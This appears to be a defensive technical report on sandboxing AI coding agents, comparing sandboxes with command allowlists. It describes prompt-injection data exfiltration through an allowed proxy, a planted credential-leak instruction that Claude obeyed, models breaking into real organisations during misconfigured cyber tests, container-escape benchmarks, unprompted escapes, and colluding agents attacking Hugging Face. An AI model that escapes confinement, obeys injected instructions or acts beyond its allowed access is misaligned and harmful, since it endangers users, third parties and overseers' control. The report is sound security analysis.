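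If the edited test tries to change a file in the user's home folder, the kernel refuses the system call and returns an error, much as it would for a file that belongs to somebody else. If the test only writes a report into the workspace, the call succeeds. The model can still run any code by editing a test, but that code can't change files outside the folders that the user opened.

Some files inside the workspace also need protection because other programs will load them later, outside the sandbox. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings could give later commands more permissions. Claude Code therefore blocks changes to its own settings, shell startup files and the scripts that git runs automatically. Codex also protects its own configuration and git's folder. Claude Code users can lift this protection only by turning off file limits altogether. Some git operations fail when they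 need to replace a protected file.

### How each operating system enforces the limits

On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command inside namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the file tree or the network. Containers are built from the same kernel features. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex uses bubblewrap to make the whole disk read-only, make the workspace writable again, and give the command a network that connects to nothing.

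Linux also has two features, Landlock and seccomp, that work without a separate view of the system. With Landlock, a process gives the kernel a list of the folders it still needs, and the kernel blocks the process and its children from all other folders. The process can't later withdraw the list, and the limits last for as long as it runs, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about a sandbox built on Landlock. Seccomp filters system calls, so it can block a whole type of request.

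*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that uses Landlock for files, network ports and communication between processes, and seccomp for dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Neither needs administrator rights.

Whether to allow a system call sometimes depends on details that are known only while the program runs, such as the address it is connecting to. In these cases, seccomp can pause the call and let a supervising program outside the sandbox decide whether to allow it. But the address is in the sandboxed program's memory, so another part of that program could change it after the supervisor checks it and before the kernel reads it. To prevent this, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself.

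The supervisor can also check a command's name and arguments. Wang and Zheng use these only to tighten the limits, because hostile code can rename or reimplement a tool.

In November 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). By July 2026, bubblewrap had replaced Landlock, which remained only as a fallback.

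macOS has a built-in framework called Seatbelt, which enforces a policy written in its own small language. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) shows a simplified version of the policy Codex generates. The policy first denies everything, then allows reading and lists the folders where the command may write. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, applied to what a process can access instead of to program names.

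None of Windows' built-in mechanisms suited a coding agent. Wiesen considered three of them. The first was for apps that know in advance what they will need. The second was a disposable virtual machine, separate from the user's real project and missing from the Home edition of Windows. The third would have opened the workspace to every low-trust process on the computer. OpenAI built its own sandbox, which gives commands an extra identity. Windows allows a write only if both the user and this identity have permission.

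The first version tried to block network access by setting environment variables that pointed networking tools at a dead address. Tools that followed these settings could not connect, but any program could ignore them and open a connection directly. Wiesen considered this too risky. The current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account and has the firewall block that account's outgoing traffic, so setup now needs administrator permission.

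### Why file and network limits need each other

An agent without network access can't install packages, so Claude Code lets commands reach selected sites through a proxy, a program that relays connections. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested site's name against the user's list. On Linux, commands have no other route to the network, and on macOS, Seatbelt normally blocks every other route.

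Like the first Windows sandbox, Claude Code uses environment variables to direct tools to the proxy, but in Claude Code a program that ignores these variables can't connect. Most database drivers ignore them, so they can't reach even a permitted site.

When a command needs access to a new site, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can allow the site for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude lists the sites a command needs, and the model that judges commands also reviews the list. Approval then covers only that command. Installing packages requires the network, but the tests that follow often don't, and a single boundary for the whole session would give the tests the same access as the installation.

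Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that limits on file access and network access are effective only together. If network access is unrestricted, an agent under an attacker's influence can read the user's private login keys and send them out. If file access is unrestricted, the agent can alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use that program's network access.

By default, Claude Code and Codex let commands read nearly the whole disk, including files that hold passwords. Unless the user blocks access to those files, only the sandbox's network restrictions keep commands from sending their contents off the machine.

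Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so users have to name the ones they want to protect. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder instead of a password and have the proxy insert the real password into requests to permitted sites, so the command can use the password without holding it. The user must turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic for this to work. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents in small virtual machines, in which the proxy also removes the real value from replies.

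### How much the sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxes differ in what separates the code from the rest of the machine. The start-up times in this table come from Wang and Zheng, who give none for remote machines.

| Design | What it shares with the user's computer | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | the kernel, and usually a view of the real files | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
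| Container | the kernel | 300 ms (Docker) |
| gVisor | the kernel, behind a substitute | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine | the hardware, through a virtual machine monitor | 100 ms (Firecracker) |
| Remote machine | nothing, apart from what the user sends | depends on the service |

Process sandboxes and ordinary containers, including the ones Overleaf uses for LaTeX, let code make requests directly to the host's kernel, so one serious kernel bug can be enough for an escape. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) makes this point about containers. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from the threats that Sandlock is meant to stop.

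gVisor puts a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. The substitute handles the code's system calls, so the code has much less direct contact with the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in its chat product.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon uses for its cloud services, is small and emulates only a few devices. A remote virtual machine also runs the code on hardware separate from the user's computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-generated code in isolated environments such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

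This ranking rests mostly on reasoning about designs. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than small virtual machines but finds Seatbelt harder to compare, since it shares the host's kernel but enforces a specific policy inside it. Tests of whether models can escape don't yet settle the order. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), one benchmark built to test this covers only Docker-type containers, not gVisor or small virtual machines.

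What the user places inside a sandbox can matter more than how strong the sandbox is. An agent in a virtual machine with the user's whole home folder attached can delete more than an agent in a process sandbox that can write to only one project. Anthropic's desktop product Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected, some of which can be read-only or protected from deletion. Cowork keeps the user's stored credentials outside the virtual machine.

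### What isolation costs in time

Start-up time matters most when an agent creates a new sandbox for every command. At 30 commands a minute, a 300-millisecond start takes up nine seconds of each minute, while a 6-millisecond start takes up less than a fifth of a second. If the agent keeps one container for a whole session, the delay happens only once. Services can also keep a pool of sandboxes already running.

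The table's ranking of the three slower designs is not very reliable. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, and Overleaf's containers were already starting in less time in 2018 than the table gives for Docker. Wang and Zheng also developed Sandlock, and they call their evaluation preliminary. The gap between a process sandbox and the other designs is large enough to be reliable despite these problems.

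There is less evidence about speed once a program is running. Wang and Zheng found no measurable slowdown for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. This is weak evidence about software builds, which may open thousands of files. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of its documentation, calls the overhead minimal but says some file operations may be slightly slower. gVisor adds more overhead to programs that make many system calls, and Wang and Zheng expect slowdowns and compatibility problems with build tools.

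### Shell commands only, or the whole agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run inside its own process and follow permission rules instead. If a user sets the sandbox to block a password file, a shell command can't open that file, but the reading tool still can unless a permission rule forbids it.

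Permission rules work better for file-editing tools than for shell commands, because a request to edit a file names both the file and the change.

The shell sandbox does not confine hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, or local servers that give Claude extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Both run with the user's full access, so Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

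Another option is to sandbox the whole agent instead of only the commands it runs. Anthropic offers a separate program that runs all of Claude Code under the same bubblewrap or Seatbelt limits, with little extra setup. A ready-made container takes more work to set up, and a virtual machine takes the most. Codex's sandbox falls between confining only commands and confining the whole agent, since OpenAI's *Sandbox* says it applies to both the commands Codex starts and its built-in file operations.

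An agent that runs inside the sandbox has to reach the model provider and write to its own configuration folder, which its commands don't need to do. Anthropic warns that a session could leave hooks or permission rules in this folder that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Users have to block those particular files themselves.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version of Cowork ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, and no outside process had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, so Claude can now help diagnose the failure. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code.

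### Which agents have a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven agents, three of which had their own operating-system sandbox. The sandboxes in Codex and Google's Gemini CLI supported Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code's sandbox supported Linux and macOS and was off by default, as it still is.

OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent could run commands in containers, and Hermes could run them in containers, on remote machines or through hosted services. When Hermes ran commands directly on the user's computer, it relied on a gate that blocked commands matching listed patterns.

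The remaining five, Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw, had no sandbox. By default, Mistral Vibe approved a list of read-only commands and normally asked about others, while OpenCode allowed almost everything inside the project folder and asked before going outside it, and Pi ran its built-in tools with all the user's permissions and no prompts.

Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The difference between Claude Code's shell commands and its other tools shows that this worry is reasonable. But a clearly documented partial boundary still stops some harm, and a Pi user who doesn't install an extension has none.

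Another reason for leaving out a native sandbox is that it takes thousands of lines of code. The study found that the developers of even some of the largest agents had put their effort into other protections. The eleven agents aren't a representative sample, since the researchers chose them for variety, and one of them, OpenClaw, is mainly a messaging assistant. The Claude Code data is also from March 2026.

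Users can add a sandbox from another developer. Prasakis lists 22, including SideKernel, and 12 of them give the agent its own kernel. In an informal survey for the same paper, fewer than 40% of 68 coding agent users said they ran their agents in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a startup community and a university, and treats the results as anecdotal. Some respondents may have had a built-in sandbox without realising it, because Codex turns one on by default.

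### What 84% fewer prompts means

A sandbox limits what commands can do, so an agent can run them inside it without asking the user for permission. In October 2025, *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

This figure measures the reduction in prompts, not how many attacks the sandbox stops. Turning off every prompt would bring it to 100% without protecting anyone. Anthropic repeated the figure in its 2026 account of how it contains Claude, but gave no sample size or time period.

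Fewer prompts might still improve safety by reducing approval fatigue. The remaining prompts also matter more, because many concern a new site or a command that would run outside the sandbox. But the 84% figure does not measure whether developers read those prompts more carefully.

Users give up some oversight in return. With automatic approval on, a shell command can change files in the workspace without a prompt, even in a mode where Claude's editing tool would need permission. Claude Code still applies the user's deny rules and prompts the user before some dangerous deletions. People who want to review every command can use the sandbox with the ordinary prompts.

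### The exceptions that builds need

Real projects soon run into the sandbox's default limits. A package manager may keep downloaded files in the home folder, a test may need a database already running on the computer, and a build may use Docker, which doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Each problem can be solved by loosening the limits.

The simplest way to widen an agent's write access is to make another folder writable. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI adds a general development folder so that each project doesn't have to be set up separately. If that folder holds all of a developer's projects, though, an agent working on one can change the others.

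Users can likewise permit another site. OpenAI allows destinations it expects, blocks those it doesn't want, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Access to local services is harder to control. On macOS, a Claude Code setting lets commands connect to every service on the same computer. If one of those services, such as a debugger, doesn't require a password, a command could use it to act outside the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command has a private local network, so one that needs to connect directly to the developer's database has to run outside the sandbox.

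Claude Code can run chosen commands outside the sandbox every time. It may also retry a command there if the sandbox made it fail. The retry normally needs the user's approval, though an existing allow rule can supply it, and users can turn retries off. Any command run outside the sandbox has the user's full access. Anthropic warns about exempting an interpreter or a script inside the workspace, because Claude can write the code that then runs.

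A sandbox can also be missing without anyone choosing an exception. If a required package isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. This default isn't fail-safe, but a setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. Some recent versions of Ubuntu block the namespaces that bubblewrap needs until the user changes the configuration.

Anthropic and OpenAI give different advice about exceptions to the sandbox. When a tool needs access to one more folder, Anthropic recommends opening that folder and keeping the tool in the sandbox. OpenAI says that a rule letting a particular command run outside the sandbox is often better than broadly expanding access. OpenAI's approach limits which commands get the exception but not what they can access, so it may suit a tool with a narrow, fixed job. Anthropic's approach is safer for a test runner, because the model can edit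 the tests and so change what the runner executes.

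## What a sandbox does not prevent

Even a sandbox with no exceptions leaves room for harm, because it controls what a process can reach but not what the process does there or what happens to the results afterwards. Better settings can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. Other failures come from a particular setup, such as a forgotten network connection or an unpatched kernel, and the operator can fix those without giving up isolation.

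### Damage inside the workspace

An agent that can write to a project can also ruin it, since the kernel can't distinguish a repair from a new bug. Anthropic warns that this applies to every form of isolation that gives Claude Code a writable project folder. Its published remedy is to narrow access. Cowork has read-only and no-delete modes, and a company's administrators can decide which folders employees may attach. Read-only access suits reference material, but a coding agent has to change the code. The no-delete mode prevents deletion, though an agent can presumably still replace a file's contents with something useless. For source code, a second copy that the agent can't reach is probably more useful, because a person can compare the two and restore what was lost.

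A strong sandbox can also make damage harder to notice. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside it. The virtual machine that isolated Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. This problem applies more to virtual machines than to isolation in general, because the host's tools can still monitor processes in a process sandbox.

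A command allowlist would help a little with damage inside the workspace. If the list leaves out deletion commands, it stops an agent from running one by mistake, which a sandbox with a writable workspace does not. But code in a test file can delete the same files, and an allowlist is no better than a kernel at recognising a bad edit. Damage inside the workspace is therefore a weakness of isolation as a design, but not much of a reason to prefer an allowlist.

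### Leaks through permitted destinations

An agent that needs the network for one purpose can often use the same connection for another. Cowork's proxy had to let code contact Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its list. Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data got out.

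Anthropic now regards each entry in the list of permitted sites as permission to do anything that can be done through that site, which in this case included uploading files to any customer's account. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. TeX Live's maintainers had the same problem with MetaPost and extractbb, where permitting a program by name also permitted functions that nobody had meant to allow.

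To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to its service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, since each request must now carry proof of the authority it uses.

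It works because Anthropic runs the service and knows what a legitimate request looks like. A user who permits a large public site has a harder time telling a leak from an ordinary upload, because both can go to that site. Anthropic gives GitHub, where many projects keep their code, as an example of a site broad enough to let data out.

In Claude Code, the standard proxy also relies on the site name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach a site that isn't on the list. Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic for users who need a stronger guarantee. A more elaborate filter can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers found a weakness in how one widely used sandbox handled certificates, which could let data reach unapproved destinations.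 A developer can fix a weakness like that, but the leak from Cowork did not depend on a fault in how the list was enforced.

Passwords and access tokens make a leak worse, so they are usually kept outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and issues a more limited credential for use inside the sandbox, according to Anthropic. Cowork gets a restricted token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own. Code in the sandbox then cannot steal the user's main credential, but it can still do anything the limited one allows. If that includes uploading to a project, the agent can upload a bad version. The credential's permissions and lifetime may therefore matter more than where it is stored.

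These limits are worth having despite the gaps, as an exercise inside Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine instructions but included a request to send stored cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could have stopped this, because the instruction came from the user and a classifier would have had nothing unusual to detect.

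A permission prompt would have gone to the employee who had just pasted in the instructions. A command allowlist could have stopped the transfer only if it left out every program that can open a network connection and blocked unlisted programs without prompting. Such a list would have to leave out interpreters and test runners as well as the obvious network tools.

Cutting the network connection prevents this kind of leak from commands inside the sandbox, so the leak is a weakness of isolation only when the agent's work needs a connection. With or without a sandbox, Claude Code still sends the user's prompts and the files Claude reads to the model provider.

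### Output that other programs trust

After a compile, a LaTeX service returns a PDF and a log and can discard everything else. The PDF can still carry hidden data or JavaScript, but the author only wants to look at it, so the service can refuse the riskier features without making the PDF much less useful.

A coding agent returns source code, build scripts and settings that are meant to be run outside the sandbox, generally on a developer's computer, a test server or a customer's machine, and often with far more access than they had inside it. The sandbox covers nearly all the code execution a LaTeX document causes, but only a program's first runs. Overleaf's experience is therefore good evidence about confining a compile, but weaker evidence about confining agents.

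A program written by the agent can run outside the sandbox even if nobody runs it deliberately, because many tools load project files automatically. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026) that in almost every escape they found across several coding agents, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

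Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's contents take effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, a project's settings could define a hook that Claude Code ran at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision before reading or running any configuration from the project. It advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

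Waiting for the user's consent protects someone who has just downloaded a stranger's project. It protects less when the agent changes the settings of a project the user already trusts, because the user has already given consent. In that case the sandbox has to stop the agent from writing to the settings files, as Claude Code's shell sandbox does for its own settings and several other files.

Anthropic's separate program for confining the whole agent also protects a set of such files. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens, so it also covers projects that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it lists the protected files once, at launch, and doesn't cover anything created later. Anthropic tells users to review the writable folders after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything new that the session created.

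A list of protected files is a denylist, so whoever writes it has to know every file that any program on the computer might load. A gap of this kind let three attacks past Kim and colleagues' standard sandbox. A more general remedy is to keep the agent's output confined until a person has read the changes, for example by running the project's tests in a container on the test server too.

Text can cause the same trouble as code if an agent reads it again later. Anthropic expects injected instructions to persist more as agents keep more notes and memories between sessions, because agents reload this material each time they start. It suggests checking the material with classifiers at the start of a session.

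A command allowlist offers almost no protection when an agent creates a file that another program later loads. The agent can create the file with its editing tool, and the other program loads it without going through the agent's permission checks. A permission rule can block the editing tool from changing a particular file, but without a sandbox, a test the agent is allowed to run could still write to it.

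When an agent produces software, the need to trust its output is a weakness of isolation itself, because code has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Automatic loading of settings is a fault in particular tools that their developers can fix.

### A boundary left open by mistake

An operator can also misconfigure a sandbox. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the test environments, so the models could reach real systems without escaping the sandbox.

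In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Anthropic was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

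*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident, from January, found in transcripts that the company's first review had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic still believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all of the incidents, but it calls secure infrastructure only one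 of several necessary layers.

The open connection was a flaw in one setup, and the intended sandbox would have prevented the break-ins. But it also shows how long such an error can last. A LaTeX sandbox that is too loose works normally, whereas one that is too tight fails as soon as a compile can't find its fonts. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in any system where safety depends on somebody remembering to forbid something.

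In August, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests start with no internet access except a connection to the model, and keep access keys outside the environment. Under these rules, someone must verify the configuration before every evaluation, and testers should also have the model look for and report weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

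Under the rules, testers should also state limits in prompts as instructions, such as "Do not use the internet", rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false. They should confirm that each task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task often looks for a solution elsewhere.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors against the three original incidents, the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The judge from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This somewhat supports Anthropic's decision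 to hide the agent's explanations from the auto mode judge.

Safer defaults can reveal some mistakes without anyone having to look for them. If the settings file is missing, Anthropic's program for confining the whole agent starts with the network blocked and almost nothing writable. If the file is damaged, the program won't start. In both cases the agent can't do its work, so the user soon notices the mistake.

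A command allowlist would have made little difference to these incidents. The models' task was to attack a machine over a network, so any workable list would have included the tools needed. Once allowed, those tools could be used against a real company as well as the practice machine. A list of permitted addresses can prevent that, but it is a network limit of the kind the sandbox should have enforced.

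Checking the configuration also does not help when internet access is intentional. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a test where the testers had connected it on purpose.

### Flaws in the boundary itself

Even a correctly drawn boundary depends on software that may have bugs. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can exploit such bugs. The researchers, from AISI and the University of Oxford, built 18 tasks, each with a known weakness planted in a container or the software around it. They told the model to escape and read a file on the host, but not which weakness to look for. The host was a virtual machine, so a successful escape did no harm.

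Each model made five attempts at each task. The first models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. Newer models, added after publication, could use up to 100 million.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Attempts that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
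| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

The last four rates come from the paper's failure counts and assume 90 attempts per model. The paper's update gives a slightly higher rate for Claude Opus 4.5, 56%. None of the original models solved any task at the two hardest levels. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once.

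Part of this rise comes from the larger token limit, since models generally succeeded more often when they could use more text. But the scores probably understate what the newest models can do. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the model's attack had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues counted these as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's work.

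The scores measure what a capable model can do when a container has a known flaw, not how likely an agent is to escape from a real one. The planted weaknesses guaranteed a way out, the models had instructions to find it, and nobody was watching for an attack. The scores also don't measure how many real containers have such flaws, but there is some evidence that even specialists can easily leave them behind. While building the benchmark, the researchers discovered that the models had used four escape routes nobody had intended.

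Careful configuration removes the easiest escape routes, and installing updates promptly closes known holes in the kernel and the container software. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the original results, notes that every successful escape used a publicly known weakness. For flaws that nobody has found yet, the best protection is more than one boundary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers a virtual machine the minimum where strong separation matters, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Marchand and colleagues likewise advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

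Sharing the host's kernel is a weakness of some sandboxes, but an operator can choose one with a separate kernel. The benchmark didn't cover the process sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, but its kernel tasks are probably relevant to them too.

A separate kernel does not guarantee containment either. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test which found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine was not enough to contain a current model with strong cybersecurity skills. In Anthropic's own products, the virtual machine software, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable, but a proxy the company wrote itself failed. Those products mostly face ordinary use, though, while the test used a model unusually good at finding flaws.

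Separate sandboxes can also fail to isolate agents from one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and it has its unreleased models try to escape so that engineers can fix any weaknesses this reveals.

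A model that can exploit a sandbox flaw will sometimes do so without being told to. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures cut this by up to 96%. They included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and using auto mode's judge. The scenarios were tempting by design, so the rate in everyday work is probably much lower. But explaining the rules works only if the model cooperates, and an attacker who controls the model through prompt injection may stop it from cooperating.

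A very strict command allowlist could make an escape harder. An attack on the kernel usually needs code that makes unusual system calls, and a model limited to a few simple utilities can't easily produce such code. That protection largely disappears once the list includes a compiler or a test runner. Seccomp is a better way to apply the same idea because it restricts the system calls themselves, so it still works when the model has written the program that makes them.

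## The same commands tested on both designs

Most studies of these defences test either a gate or a sandbox, each on its own cases, so their results are hard to compare. Li's ParseGap study, published in November 2026, tested the same commands on the gates of eight coding agents and on the sandbox that comes with one of them. Gates were already known to fail. Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass an agent's shell approval, though 113 concerned a single open-source agent.

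### How the study compared verdicts with effects

All eight agents pass the text of an approved command to a shell, which interprets it again. ParseGap tests whether the gate's decision matches what the shell does.

For each command, Li ran the agent's own checking code, unmodified, and recorded the verdict. Li also ran the same command in a shell with no gate, inside a container with no network connection and a freshly reset project folder. Monitoring tools recorded which programs started and which files changed in the project and in a few places outside it.

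The main policy was read-only. It permitted 18 programs for inspecting files, six read-only git operations and restricted forms of two other tools. A command broke the policy if it started any other program or made a lasting change to a file. Li wrote this policy in each agent's own rule format, as faithfully as the format allowed.

A command counted as an attack case only if it broke the policy when the shell ran it. Otherwise a gate would get credit for blocking malformed commands that could never have done anything. This left 4,174 cases in six groups.

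| Kind of case | Number | Share the gates allowed, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from published advisories | 33 | 6.1% to 63.6% |
| Combinations of shell grammar | 405 | 1.5% to 55.8% |
| Attack templates | 968 | 0.9% to 45.9% |
| Automatic variations on commands | 2,685 | 3.6% to 48.7% |
| Permitted programs with harmful arguments | 55 | 16.4% to 85.5% |
| Changes to project files | 28 | 14.3% to 96.4% |

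Li reported the newly found flaws privately on 22 November, gave developers 90 days to fix them, and left the details needed to trigger the unfixed ones out of the published paper.

### Three gaps between approval and effect

Li traced the failures to 17 causes, of which 15 were defects and two were permissive defaults for running without a user present. Thirteen of the defects fall into three types of gap.

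Seven defects occur because the gate and the shell can parse the same text differently. Typically the gate finds one command where the shell finds two, so the gate never checks the second. One of these defects was in a parsing library that two of the agents shared. Both agents had rules forbidding the hidden command, but the parser never passed that command to the rules. Filters in LaTeX previewers had failed in much the same way when a document changed how TeX parsed it.

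A permitted program may do more than its name suggests, even when the gate and the shell agree about which programs will run. A program for viewing or sorting text may also be able to write its result to a file, start a helper program or take instructions from an environment variable. TeX Live's maintainers had this problem with MetaPost and extractbb. The 55 cases in the table test for this problem using only programs on the permitted list. Each of the eight gates allowed between 9 and 47 of them, and six allowed at least 39.

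Better parsing does little to close this gap. Five gates allowed about a tenth or less of the cases in each of the three largest groups, which mostly tested unusual syntax. Three of those five still allowed at least 39 of the 55. A fourth, which had 15 handwritten checks for particular programs, allowed 20. Like any denylist, those checks could block only the dangerous arguments that someone had thought of in advance.

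Finally, approving a command may also remove its sandbox. In one agent, a user can turn on a read-only sandbox and also allow inspection programs to run without a prompt. If every command on a line matches an allow rule, the agent runs the line without the sandbox. A user who adds such a rule to avoid prompts for harmless commands can therefore turn off the sandbox for those commands without realising it.

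Two defects did not fall into these gaps. In one, a gate correctly flagged a nested command as needing approval, but an allow rule for the outer command overrode the flag. In the other, an agent's built-in check for dangerous commands classified most harmful commands as safe.

### The sandbox on the same cases

Li ran three of the six groups in that agent's read-only sandbox with no allow rules. None of the commands left a lasting change to a file.

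| Cases | Lasting file changes in the sandbox alone | Cases that ran unsandboxed with allow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from published advisories (33) | 0 | 7 |
| Permitted programs with harmful arguments (55) | 0 | 39 |
| Changes to project files (28) | 0 | 15 |

Each number in the last column is the number of cases the gate allowed, because an allow verdict removes the sandbox. For the cases tested, an agent with both defences was therefore no better protected than one with the gate alone. Li calculated the numbers from the gate's verdicts and then checked the behaviour in ten live runs. The agent never started its sandbox in those runs, and all ten attacks took effect.

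The comparison favours the sandbox somewhat. A gate failed if it allowed any prohibited effect, including starting an unlisted program, whereas Li scored the sandbox only on lasting file changes. Eighteen of the 55 cases involved starting another program, and some of those programs may well have run inside the sandbox, even though they couldn't save anything.

The study also did not score leaks, meaning approved commands that read files outside the workspace. Sandboxes often let commands read most of the disk by default, so this one could have done worse on a test of leaks. The zeros in the table are good evidence that a read-only sandbox stops commands from changing files, but not that it stops them from reading private ones.

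With writes to the project allowed, the sandbox permitted all 20 ordinary changes to project files, as configured, and blocked all eight attempts to change git's own files. It also prevented any change outside the workspace in the 968 cases built from attack templates. This agent's faulty check for dangerous commands, which applies when no rule matches, had classed 954 of those cases as safe. The sandbox therefore provided nearly all the protection for files outside the project.

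Files inside the project had almost no protection. The same check classed 27 of the 28 cases as safe, including the deletion of a whole folder. A sandbox can't fix this, but a gate that recognised more of the destructive commands could at least require approval before they run.

### What happened when models issued the commands

A faulty verdict does harm only if an agent issues the command, so Li ran all eight complete agents with two current models, in 46 attack trials per model. The attack took effect in 45 trials with one model and 34 with the other, and at least once for every pairing of agent and model. In 56 control trials, the agents allowed harmless commands and blocked forbidden ones, so the gates were on.

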